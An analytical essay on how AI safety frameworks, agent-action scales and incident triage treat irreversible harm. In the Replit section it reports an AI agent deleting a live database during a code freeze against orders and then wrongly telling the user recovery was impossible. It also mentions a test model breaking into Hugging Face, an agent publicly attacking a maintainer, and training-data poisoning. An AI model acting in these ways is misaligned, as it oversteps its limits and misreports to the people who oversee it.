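The best reply is that the companies are choosing what to prepare for, and either property can prevent an effective response after the event. The nerve gas acts too quickly for anyone to respond, while the infection gives doctors a year but they have no cure. Employers have both the time and the means to correct the payroll error, so a developer can more safely leave it to them. On this view, both halves of the test are ways to check whether people could wait until the outcome occurs and still prevent its worst effects.

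The reply works for those three cases but not for the bank attack. The attack is too fast to intercept, but the banks can restore the money afterwards.

This error is tolerable in a rule for choosing risks, because leaving out a risk that proves permanent could be far worse than wasting some effort on one that turns out to be repairable. Fast harm on this scale is also rarely repairable in full. During the week without access to their accounts, some customers would miss medical treatment and some small firms would close, and restoring the balances would not reverse either. A developer also cannot be sure in advance that the backups will work.

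The harms the test excludes are a bigger concern, because a slow harm that could be remedied at first can become permanent while nobody acts. In the payroll case, some employers may be bankrupt by the sixth year, and some workers may have lost their homes. Neither OpenAI nor Meta specifies in the criterion how soon a remedy must be available or who must pay for it.

Meta says that some catastrophic harms may fall outside its criteria because they "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable", and that it deals with those through other safety processes. But its own test excludes a harm only if it is both gradual and partly remediable. If either were enough to exclude a harm, the test would be "instantaneous and irremediable", and both the infection and the bank attack would fail. Meta probably meant the phrase as a loose illustration, but a reader who took it literally would classify half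 of the table differently.

Press summaries can easily omit half of the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* correctly lists "immediate or irreversible dangers" among the five criteria, but it also describes the framework's focus as "severe, novel, and irreversible harm". C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* mentions only that a harm is hard to reverse, while *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* mentions only that it is immediate. A reader who relied on either of these last two summaries would wrongly exclude the bank attack or the infection.

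OpenAI could easily make its decisions more useful as a record of reversibility by stating whether each Tracked Category qualified because its harm is fast, irremediable or both. It nearly does this for self-improvement. For biological weapons, it mentions possible "millions of deaths" and "few available societal safeguards", which suggests both a lasting harm and a weak response, but it doesn't say so explicitly.

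### OpenAI's second framework

Manipulation reappears in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to explain how it intends to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its threshold for severe harm is also much lower. A single incident counts if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or loss.

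OpenAI does not use the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion to define the risks this framework covers. When it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, it considers "the scale and probability of harm" and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Suppose one attack would destroy $2 billion permanently, and an equally likely attack would freeze the same sum until banks restored it. The two attacks are equal in scale and probability, unless the assessor counts only the unrepaired loss when measuring scale. OpenAI does not state which loss to count.

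OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. For cyberattacks and weapons, it has three tiers of model capability, and the upper two closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. It has no such tiers for manipulation, where it believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. That makes sense for an influence operation that takes months to build an audience, because investigators have time to find it and close its accounts. Monitoring would work less well for a fabricated story released the night before an election, because investigators might not remove the story until after people had voted.

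The two documents are compatible, because OpenAI wrote them for different purposes. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law, and acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. But the phrase "OpenAI's framework" is now ambiguous. Only one of the two frameworks covers manipulation, and only the Preparedness Framework uses irremediability to choose which risks to track.

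### How widely developers share the criterion

The reasoning behind the test has spread beyond OpenAI and Meta to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies as well as Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says safety frameworks are especially valuable for risks with four features: the model adds to the danger posed by existing tools, the effects could be severe and widespread, there is a credible route to extreme harm, and the effects "could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered".

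These closely match Meta's four criteria, but the last one differs in two ways. The Forum refers to irreversibility rather than a lack of feasible remedies, and it includes effects that are only potentially irreversible. The toxin in the wells would therefore meet the Forum's last criterion more easily than Meta's. A feasible remedy exists, but the toxin might kill people if the treatment programme failed, so its effects are potentially irreversible.

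The Forum was surveying common practice, and it acknowledges that developers' frameworks differ in their risks and thresholds. Its description of what frameworks are good for does not require Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Amazon to apply an either-or test in their own. In its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Someone classifying a harm under one of these policies should use the wording of the developer's current version and not assume that the developer included a risk because its harm is irreversible.

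### Which versions are current

Meta has replaced its framework but kept the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, with the same wording as in 2025. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new Advanced AI Scaling Framework on 8 April. It updates the original and adds loss of control to the risks covered. The original framework required Meta to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk. Under the new one, a model can reach the Critical level if continued development could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, and Meta may continue only if the catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels.

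OpenAI's position is less settled. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It was doing so because an unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and an upcoming model called Astra appeared to have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described the plan more mildly, saying OpenAI was "looking to evolve" the framework. OpenAI already tracked cyberattacks, so neither event gives it a particular reason to change the fifth criterion.

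In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time and still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the source of the threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes new requirements for training and release, including safety cases and stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended. Because these practices are changing faster than the framework's published criteria, anyone who cites "instantaneous or irremediable" as OpenAI's test should give the date of the version they used.

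## Judging whether an AI agent's action can be undone

Safety frameworks deal with catastrophes that a model might one day make possible. A company that lets an AI agent edit files, send messages or change a database has to judge, perhaps many times an hour, whether anyone could undo the agent's next action.

### Why the action and the harm need separate labels

An incident form with only one box for "reversible" can make a harmless action look worse than a harmful one. Suppose an office agent deletes the only copy of a five-year-old server log that nobody will ever want. The deletion is permanent but harms no one. Now suppose a hospital's agent cancels a patient's scan by mistake, and a receptionist reinstates the booking a month later. The cancellation has been reversed, but the patient's tumour has grown in the meantime.

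Someone can usually tell beforehand whether an action can be undone, based on what the tool does and what backups exist. But whether the harm can be undone depends on who was relying on the old state, which may not become clear for weeks.

Waghmare and Sufi propose a five-level scale in their study of agents' actions. They treat reversibility as a complement to severity, not a replacement for it. They label each action assuming that the tool works as requested, so the label covers a case where an agent asks for the wrong file to be deleted and the tool deletes it, but not one where the tool malfunctions and corrupts the disk.

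### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version tells models to "minimize side effects — especially irreversible ones". Its examples of side effects include buying tickets, sending emails and deleting files. Models should favour approaches that are easy to reverse, and prefer those they can reverse themselves to those the user would have to reverse. This roughly ranks actions by whether the agent, the user or nobody can undo them, although OpenAI does not name these levels.

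In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help unsubscribing from newsletters and deleting old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the agent offers to show the user the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. Archiving clears the inbox just as well, and the user can get the emails back. An agent can often achieve the same result in a more reversible way like this. When it can't, OpenAI suggested precautions such as backing up the current state, doing a trial run and writing down how to reverse each step.

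OpenAI also wanted models to avoid "bad surprises", which it defined as "unexpected, durable negative outcomes". A brief refusal like the one that caused the missed funeral might not count as "durable", but the rule about irreversible side effects would still cover it.

The same version proposed that developers record an agent's permitted scope in a structured form, with fields for the tools it may use, the latest time it may act and the most it may spend. The form had no field for reversibility, so a developer who wanted to forbid irreversible actions would have had to say so in the constraints on particular tools or in the free text.

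OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised it around five values, including minimising harm. OpenAI kept the principle on side effects but gave it less authority. According to a Japanese news report that compares the new text with the August version, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the principle moved from the "root" level, which no instruction can override, to the "user" level, which a user can explicitly override. An agent now needs explicit and specific permission for a side effect that burdens the user much more than the request implied, or that affects other people more than social norms allow.

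Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the demotion but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. One related rule remains at the root level and requires a model to treat its side effects as real, even if the task appears to be a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

The new permission test depends on how large a burden is and who bears it, not on whether the action can be undone. An expensive hotel booking might need permission even if it is fully refundable, while permanently deleting a worthless log might not. A deleted file is just as hard to recover if the user approved the deletion, so an incident record needs to include both whether the action was authorised and whether it can be undone.

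Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude discusses the reversibility of harms and of actions in separate passages. When deciding whether to help with a request, Claude should consider how severe and how reversible any harm would be. On long autonomous tasks, it should look for ways to keep working without waiting for a person, such as making its choices clear and reversible. But it should be especially cautious before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. A passage on illegitimate power also treats reversibility as partly a matter of duration, since it includes the risk of near-permanent entrenchment.

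Some developers also test for destructive behaviour and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, includes a test of whether the model preserves a user's changes and avoids destroying data by accident. During training, OpenAI had another model play a user who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for leaving those edits alone. Such a test measures how often a model avoids destroying work, but not how often the loss is irreversible, because a model that deletes a file fails whether or not a backup exists.

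### The five Reversibility Classes

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives its models a scale for reversibility. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published one called Reversibility Classes. It has five levels, each with a suggested rule for how much freedom to give the agent.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
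| R1: restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2: compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or compensate for it | Never act without explicit permission |

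None of the classes depends on how quickly an effect occurs or how long it lasts. If an action can be undone only for a limited time, developers can record that in a separate "undo window" field. The scale therefore avoids the main problem with Canada's impact levels, which pair reversibility with duration.

The two schemes also treat unknowns in opposite ways. Canadian officials who don't know an answer choose the option with the lowest score. Reversibility Classes assigns an unknown action to R4 unless the tool has trusted annotations that justify a lower class. If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class.

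R3 is the least uniform class. Besides actions that need a person's help to reverse, it automatically includes any change to access rights, passwords, the availability of a service or the physical world. Removing a colleague's access would be R3 even if an administrator could restore it in seconds. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the class combines two ideas. Because it does, someone who reads "R3" in a log can't conclude that recovery was difficult.

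#### Exact restoration

An action must meet three conditions to count as R1. A version history or a copy made beforehand must contain the full earlier state. Whoever took the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The first condition, that the information survives, isn't enough on its own. An audit log may list every value that an agent overwrote, but an agent without write access can't use the log to restore those values.

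#### Restoring and compensating

An action is R1 if undoing it restores the same state, and R2 if the restored state is different but good enough. Waghmare and Sufi found an example in SQLite, a database program. If an agent creates an ordinary table and then deletes it, the database returns to its earlier state. But if the table numbers its rows automatically, SQLite also creates an internal table to keep count, and that table remains, empty, after the deletion. Most people would accept the leftover table, but the action is R2 because the database is not exactly as it was before.

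"Compensable" has a broader meaning here than in law. An R2 action might involve paying a cancellation fee to get out of a booking, which leaves the user roughly where they started. A refund button isn't enough evidence for the label, because someone also has to know what the refund will cost and which consequences it won't undo.

#### Disclosure

Deliberately sending content to outsiders is an R4 action, even if the agent can delete the message a minute later, because the readers still know what was in it. For the same reason, a developer may cite backups to justify a lower class for a private file edit, but never for a disclosure.

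The rule puts a message saying "See you on Tuesday" in the same class, R4, as one containing a patient's psychiatric history, because nobody can unsend either. This makes sense only if severity has its own label. The number of R4 actions is also a poor measure of danger, because an agent that handled a firm's routine correspondence would take them constantly.

An edit that also notifies other people, such as moving a meeting in a shared calendar, is harder to classify. Waghmare and Sufi ignore the incidental notification and classify the edit by whether the agent can reverse it. A reviewer who counted the notification as a disclosure would choose R4. Waghmare and Sufi accept that this boundary needs clearer guidance. It probably matters a good deal in offices, where many changes trigger an email.

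### How far the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software. They labelled 333 of the tools R0, mostly tools for reading and searching. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 R4. These figures count the available tools and don't measure how often agents use them. The labels are drafts that the researchers wrote and checked with help from AI.

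Many tools already have annotations from their developers that indicate, for example, whether they only read data or can destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi converted these annotations into classes for the 481 tools they could compare. The resulting class differed from their own label for 118 tools, or about a quarter. It was higher for 85 and lower for 33.

Some disagreement was unavoidable because the annotations cannot express compensation, so they differed from the researchers' labels on all 13 comparable R2 tools. Other disagreements would change whether an agent had to ask before acting. For 20 tools, the annotations would have let the agent proceed where the researchers' label required it to ask, and for 41 the reverse was true. The comparison can't establish which was right, because nobody has independently verified the researchers' draft labels.

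Sufi, one of the two authors, also reviewed 150 tools and withheld two ratings for lack of evidence. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft labels, 67 were higher and six were lower. He gave 139 of them by approving an AI system's proposals in batches. The 51% match rate therefore does not measure accuracy or show that two people would independently agree.

The review agreed with 58 of the 68 draft labels at the ends of the scale, R0 and R4, but only 17 of the 80 in between. Agreement was lowest for R1, the restorable class. Of the 31 tools the draft put there, the review kept one and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, which lowered the overall agreement rate; weighting each class by its share of the catalogue would raise it to about 74%. But mistakes in R1 matter disproportionately because that class lets an agent change things without asking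 first.

Sufi's ratings differed from the AI's draft ratings partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could perform the recovery. Some of the drafts were also wrong. One rated a browser search tool R0 but did not account for an option that writes the results to a file.

Waghmare and Sufi separately tested how often their classes would interrupt people, using 1,209 recorded runs in which an agent did ordinary work. Their policy would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before the agent writes anything, so the finer scale did not reduce interruptions. It did better in 29 runs where an attacker had manipulated the agent and the researchers could identify the resulting action. Their policy would have required approval before that action in all 29 runs, and the simple rule in 18. All 11 extra cases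 depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible data leak, so they support that choice more than they support having five classes.

### When restoring the old state destroys later work

An agent's mistake often goes unnoticed while other people carry on working. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone then reverses the mistake. In their file experiment, an agent edited a document after the software had saved a copy, and in some versions a colleague then edited the document too. They tried three ways of reversing the agent's change, each on four test files.

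| Colleague's later edit | Put back the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

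For all four files, restoring the saved copy always returned the document to its exact state before the agent touched it. By that standard, the restoration was completely successful, even when it destroyed a colleague's paragraph.

In a similar case, an agent created a database table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then matched its original state, so an automatic check that compared only the states before and after would not have detected the loss.

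In Git, which programmers use to keep successive versions of their code, the standard way to reverse the agent's saved change is to step back one version. When a contributor had saved a newer version, this step removed the contributor's version from the project's history and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on the disk, so the work was recoverable. In the database and Git tests, a check for newer changes prevented the loss by stopping the reversal, so a person had to fix the original mistake.

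These experiments were small, used test files the researchers wrote themselves, and made edits one at a time, so they don't show how often recovery destroys work in real offices. But one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that an action is always restorable, and the Git tests produced another. Reversing a saved change in the middle of a merge restored the files but lost the markers that record the unfinished merge, although the catalogue had labelled the tool R1.

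A tool's name can also be an unreliable guide to whether its action can be undone. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox recovered the text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered text from an unsaved rich-text editor. These results show that "close tab" has no single correct reversibility class, so a developer who wants to call it restorable has to test the particular page and browser. The results can't be used to rank the browsers, which ran under different conditions.

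Marking a system as "restored" in an incident record requires checking both that the agent's mistake is gone and that legitimate work done after the mistake is still there.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent on Replit, a coding platform. He reported on social media that the agent had deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, after he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. According to Lemkin, the agent then told him that a rollback could not recover the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

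The deletion was therefore not R4, regardless of what the agent had replied. Its exact class depends on who could start the rollback. If only Lemkin could, recovery needed a person and the deletion was R3. If the agent could have started it too, the deletion may have been R1, provided that the saved version was complete, nobody outside had seen or acted on the change, and the rollback erased no newer records. The class covers only the database. Lemkin's lost time, and any harm to people who needed the records while they were missing, would need separate labels.

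The case also shows that assuming a deletion is irreversible can help before the action but do harm afterwards. An agent that assumes this about an unfamiliar deletion will stop and ask, which takes a few minutes. If Lemkin had assumed it after the deletion, he might have skipped the rollback and lost data that was still recoverable.

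## Estimating reversibility in the first hours of an incident

Lemkin found out whether his database was recoverable by trying a rollback. People responding to a larger incident seldom have such a quick test. On the first day they may know only that someone has tampered with a model's training data, or that a chatbot has been giving out private records, and they still have to decide how urgently to respond. This first sorting by urgency is called triage.

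In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) summarise their method for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. Their April 2026 report on escalation criteria describes the method at length. An assessor works through eight criteria in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means countries should coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international action is needed.

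The seventh criterion, irreversible harm, covers incidents that have stopped spreading but have left permanent damage with consequences abroad, such as a corrupted financial dataset that other countries' markets depend on.

### Four layers of recovery

To judge whether any of the harm is irreversible, the assessor considers four layers of recovery in turn.

| Layer | What the assessor has to find out | When an answer is usually possible |
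|---|---|---|
| Containment | Can anyone stop the process that is causing harm? | Within hours |
| Control | Can the responsible party direct, change or shut down the system again? | Days to weeks |
| Technical state | Can anyone recover the earlier model, data and system behaviour? | Weeks to months |
| Societal state | Can institutions, markets and public trust return to their earlier condition? | Perhaps not for years |

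Containment has familiar equivalents in other fields, such as isolating an infected computer, halting trading on an exchange, or quarantining a patient. It differs from control, because a company might prevent further damage by cutting an AI agent off from the internet and still be unable to direct it.

Recovery at the technical layer resembles restoring a database from a backup, but models are harder to restore. A developer with an older copy of a poisoned model can go back to it only if someone knows when the poisoning began. Otherwise, the developer faces the costly retraining described earlier.

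The societal layer has no real precedent in existing rules for handling incidents, which go no further than restoring the organisation that suffered the failure. The closest parallel Gomez and colleagues found is in banking, where regulators recognise that rescuing one bank does not necessarily restore confidence in the others.

Each layer is meant to be a precondition for the next. The rule is strictest for control. If nobody can regain it, the assessor must treat the technical and societal layers as completely irreversible. This is too strict, because a later layer can sometimes be reversed even when an earlier one can't. Suppose thieves copy a model and use it to empty 10,000 bank accounts. The developer may never regain control of the stolen copy, but the banks can still refund the customers. Similarly, if an election authority's software is damaged beyond repair, officials may be able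 to protect the election by holding the vote on paper, without restoring the software.

The layers can also miss harm to one person. In the earlier example of the leaked psychiatric record, the clinic could switch off its chatbot within minutes, would still control it, and would have no damaged data to restore. One leak would hardly affect public institutions. The incident would look recoverable at all four layers, even though the patient has permanently lost their privacy. Gomez and colleagues do tell assessors to consider how far anyone can reverse the harms found under an earlier criterion, which include privacy and physical harm. A careful assessor would catch the leak, but only by looking beyond the four layers.

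### Measuring what nobody can recover

For each layer, the assessor estimates D, the fraction of the change from the earlier state that nobody can reverse. D is 0 if full recovery is possible and 1 if no recovery is possible. Since the true value is rarely known on the first day, the assessor uses a worst-case D for triage, which is the highest value consistent with the first reports, and revises it as evidence arrives.

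Gomez and colleagues also show how D would fit into an estimate of the total impairment, I:

I = (C × N × D) + C_r

C is the baseline cost for each person or organisation affected, and N is the number affected. C_r is the cost of reaching a new working baseline, which may be worse than the old one.

Suppose an AI transcription tool overwrites patients' notes at 2,000 clinics, and the notes are worth £5,000 to each clinic. Backups cover a fifth of the notes, and nobody knows yet whether the original recordings survive, so the worst-case D is 0.8. Moving the clinics to a new records system will cost £1 million. The first estimate is (£5,000 × 2,000 × 0.8) + £1 million, or £9 million. A week later, the supplier finds most of the recordings, which reduces D to 0.1 and the estimate to £2 million.

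A single fraction doesn't show how the loss is distributed. A D of 0.1 could mean that every clinic has lost a tenth of its notes, which doctors might work around, or that 200 clinics have lost everything. The formula gives £2 million either way. It also needs a price for each loss, which is reasonable for clinic records but much less so for deaths or lost votes. It also uses only one D, but the assessor has estimated four.

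These problems matter less at triage because Gomez and colleagues offer the formula as background for regulators and use only the worst-case D to decide on escalation. The seventh criterion uses D only to check whether any of the harm is permanent. If D is zero, the harm is fully reversible and the criterion does not apply. For any higher D, whether 0.01 or 1, the assessor goes on to ask whether the permanent harm has consequences in other countries.

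On the first day, an assessor can rarely rule out a small permanent loss, so the worst-case D is nearly always above zero. The answer usually depends on whether the consequences cross a border.

### Why the first rating should be high

Gomez and colleagues use an argument from environmental economics to justify starting with the worst case. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered decisions such as whether to develop a natural area when the consequences are uncertain and nobody can undo the development. If better information may arrive later, waiting has an extra benefit, called quasi-option value, because the decision-maker will still be free to use it.

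*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) uses a two-period model to show how the concept works. Suppose a council can drain a wetland for farming this year or wait until next year. Draining it now would earn £6 million this year. From next year on, the drained land is equally likely to bring a gain of £40 million or, if the wetland turns out to have prevented floods, a loss of £20 million, so the expected value is £10 million. A survey due in December will show which outcome to expect.

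| Council's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Drain now | £6 million + £10 million = £16 million |
| Wait, then decide without the survey | £10 million |
| Wait, then decide with the survey | Half of £40 million = £20 million |

A council that remembered the survey would wait, because it could then drain the wetland after good news and leave it alone after bad news. If it forgot about the survey, it would drain the wetland now, since £16 million is more than £10 million. The quasi-option value is the £10 million difference between waiting with the survey and waiting without it.

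If responders give an AI incident a low rating and stand down, someone can raise the rating the next day, but by then a server may have deleted its logs, or strangers may have copied a leaked file. A high provisional rating keeps people working while they can still prevent permanent harm.

This is a good argument for caution, but it does not support rating every incident by its worst case, because quasi-option value depends on probability. If the chance of flooding were 1% instead of 50%, the value would fall from £10 million to £200,000. A worst-case D stays at 1 however unlikely total loss is, unless the evidence rules it out. Gomez and colleagues therefore apply a stricter rule than the economic argument alone justifies.

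The argument also applies only when there is still something to save. After the self-driving van killed the cyclist, no later information could restore his life. There were good reasons to rate the death as severe and to stop other vans with the same software. Stopping the vans does preserve an option, but it is the option to protect other cyclists.

### The cost of escalating too readily

Even where waiting has a quasi-option value, it may not be the best choice. If draining the wetland now earned £15 million this year instead of £6 million, the council would expect £25 million from draining now and £20 million from waiting. Fisher and Hanemann emphasise this, quoting Arrow and Fisher's statement that irreversibility is no reason in itself to reject an action. Irreversibility lowers the action's net benefit, which the decision-maker still has to weigh against the alternatives.

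Responding to an incident can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD makes the general point that policy costs, like environmental losses, may be impossible to recover, for example when someone buys equipment that has only one use. In an AI incident, a hospital that switches off its scan-reading software may miss a tumour that week. A bank that announces a possible total loss of customer records may start a bank run that a correction two days later cannot stop.

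Suppose a response costs £200,000 and would save £5 million of otherwise permanent loss if the worst case were true. The response is worthwhile if the worst case is more than 4% likely. If the response meant taking a hospital network offline, at a cost of £2 million, the worst case would need to be more than 40% likely. The worst-case D is the same for both responses, so it is not enough to decide whether to act.

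Declaring an emergency also changes who decides. Chatham House, a London policy institute, observes that authority tends to concentrate temporarily in a crisis, which lets officials and technical experts bypass people who could normally block a decision. The response can be fast if others accept that authority, but may stall if they contest it. A false alarm makes people less willing to accept it. Gomez and colleagues recognise a similar danger when the role of AI is uncertain, since needless escalation could reduce trust in the process.

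They limit the risk partly by keeping the list of automatic triggers short. An assessor escalates immediately if an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or if a developer cannot confirm that it can intervene in a system or shut it down. They consider severe and irreversible harm likely after any of these events unless someone acts quickly. Similarly, the World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

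A high initial rating is harder to defend at the societal layer. New evidence can correct a containment estimate by the evening, but evidence about public trust may take years. If assessors kept the worst-case rating until then, any incident that might plausibly damage trust would stay near the top of the triage list, and the list would no longer help them decide which incidents to handle first.

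How responders will learn more also matters. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives independently of the irreversible action from information that only the action can provide. A survey of a wetland is independent, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether a field contains oil, which strengthens the case for some drilling. Incident responders face both situations. They can usually examine a model's logs while the model is switched off, which favours a pause. But if they are watching an intruder to find out which systems he has reached, shutting everything down would end the surveillance, so they might instead leave one isolated machine running.

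The sensible compromise is to give a high provisional rating but start with measures that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as saving logs, pausing one feature or warning another country's authorities in confidence. More drastic measures, such as switching off a hospital system, should require evidence about how likely permanent harm is and whether the measure would prevent it.

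### The Pravda network

Gomez and colleagues illustrate the layers with the Pravda network, a group of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence that publishes pro-Kremlin disinformation in dozens of languages. The network and its predecessors have published about 3.6 million articles a year. Its operators designed the articles to end up in the web text that AI developers use to train models. In a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ten major chatbots repeated the network's narratives 33% of the time.

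Containment is only partly possible. Developers can block the websites they know about, but the operators can create new ones.

At the control layer, Gomez and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully restore control because no single organisation trains all the affected models. This conclusion is doubtful, because the assessor is supposed to check whether the responsible party can again direct, change or shut down its own system. The industry lacks coordination, but each developer can still do all three with its own chatbot. Nobody controlled the whole industry's training before the campaign either, so there is no central control to restore.

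If control is lost for good, the strict rule sets D to 1 at the technical and societal layers without further investigation. If each developer still has control, the assessor has to estimate D at both layers.

At the technical layer, removing the false material from every affected model would require coordinated retraining across the industry, which Gomez and colleagues consider so expensive and difficult that the contamination is effectively irreversible. They may be right about models that learned the narratives in training. But if a chatbot repeats an article it has just found through a web search, the developer can solve the problem by blocking the site. The 33% figure does not distinguish between these two causes. Developers also replace their models regularly, so they could filter the data for the next model without retraining the current one, although material from unknown sites might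 still get through.

Gomez and colleagues see no clear way to recover the societal state, including public trust in what AI systems say. Estimating D would require a measurement of trust from before the campaign, and fully restoring that trust might not be desirable. If people used to believe chatbots too readily, some loss of trust is an improvement. A better aim would be for people to trust accurate answers and doubt false ones.

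When full restoration is impractical, Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on a target state and measuring D as the harm that would remain in that state. One country might accept a model with some contamination because it performs well enough for local use. But people in another country may read the same model's answers and have no way to inspect or retrain it. A target that one government negotiates for itself can therefore leave harm for people whom that government does not represent.

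The case also fits triage poorly because it had no first hours. The operators built much of their infrastructure years before AI systems began to repeat its content, and investigators connected the incidents only months or years after they happened. Under another criterion, assessors group related incidents that occur within about 30, 60 or 90 days of one another, depending on what they have in common. The window for grouping these incidents could therefore have expired before anyone recognised the connection, and assessors have no procedure for reopening it.

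### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the whole method, including the criterion for irreversible harm, on ten incidents, nine of which were in the AI Incident Database. They chose the incidents to cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and some newer problems, such as interactions between several AI agents. For each incident, they worked through the criteria and asked which one would have triggered escalation, and on what evidence. They then changed some of the facts to see whether the result would change.

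Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international action.

| Incident | Result | Main reason | Part played by irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Severe harm in several countries | None |
| Grok produced sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Spread to at least 12 jurisdictions | Supporting: nobody can recall the images |
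| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed its database | Alert | Near miss | None |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severity or international spread | Supporting: some users died |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Warning of worse to come | Some permanent harm, but not across borders |
| Police in India stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed use of AI | None |
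| Israel's military used AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion | None |
| OpenAI did not report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm | None |
| Russia ran an influence campaign | Escalate | Severe combined harm | Supporting: false material in model weights |
| The Pravda network poisoned training data | Escalate | Severe combined harm | Supporting: same reason |

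Irreversibility supported several of the decisions to escalate, but the seventh criterion never decided a result by itself. Gomez and colleagues would have needed a contained incident of moderate severity that did permanent damage with effects abroad, like the corrupted financial dataset, to test it properly. None of the ten incidents fit that description, and the closest was the agent's attack on the software maintainer, where the permanent harm did not cross a border.

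The discarded cases show why the three results cannot be used as a scale of reversibility. The military case involved allegations of mass civilian deaths and would have been the most severe of the ten. Gomez and colleagues discarded it because existing rules contain a military exclusion, though they do not propose one themselves. The deaths in the school shooting were equally permanent, but that case was discarded based on the finding that AI had been a possible way to detect the danger, not a cause of it.

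The test was useful for finding weaknesses, but it cannot show how accurate the method is. The researchers who designed the criteria also chose the incidents and applied the criteria to them, and no independent assessor had already established the right answers. Two of the ten incidents overlap, because the Pravda case is part of the larger Russian campaign. Much of the evidence belonged to AI developers. In the espionage case, Anthropic developed the model, detected and investigated the attack, and published the findings, and outsiders could not verify the main claims.

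The written accounts also disagree in places. Gomez and colleagues attribute the escalation of the psychological-harm case to its severity in one passage and to its international spread in another. For contained incidents, the main description has the assessor go from the question of spread to the criterion for irreversible harm, but a detailed appendix skips that criterion and goes straight to near misses. This is probably an error left over from an earlier numbering, but anyone who followed the appendix would never consider the incidents that the irreversibility criterion is meant to cover.

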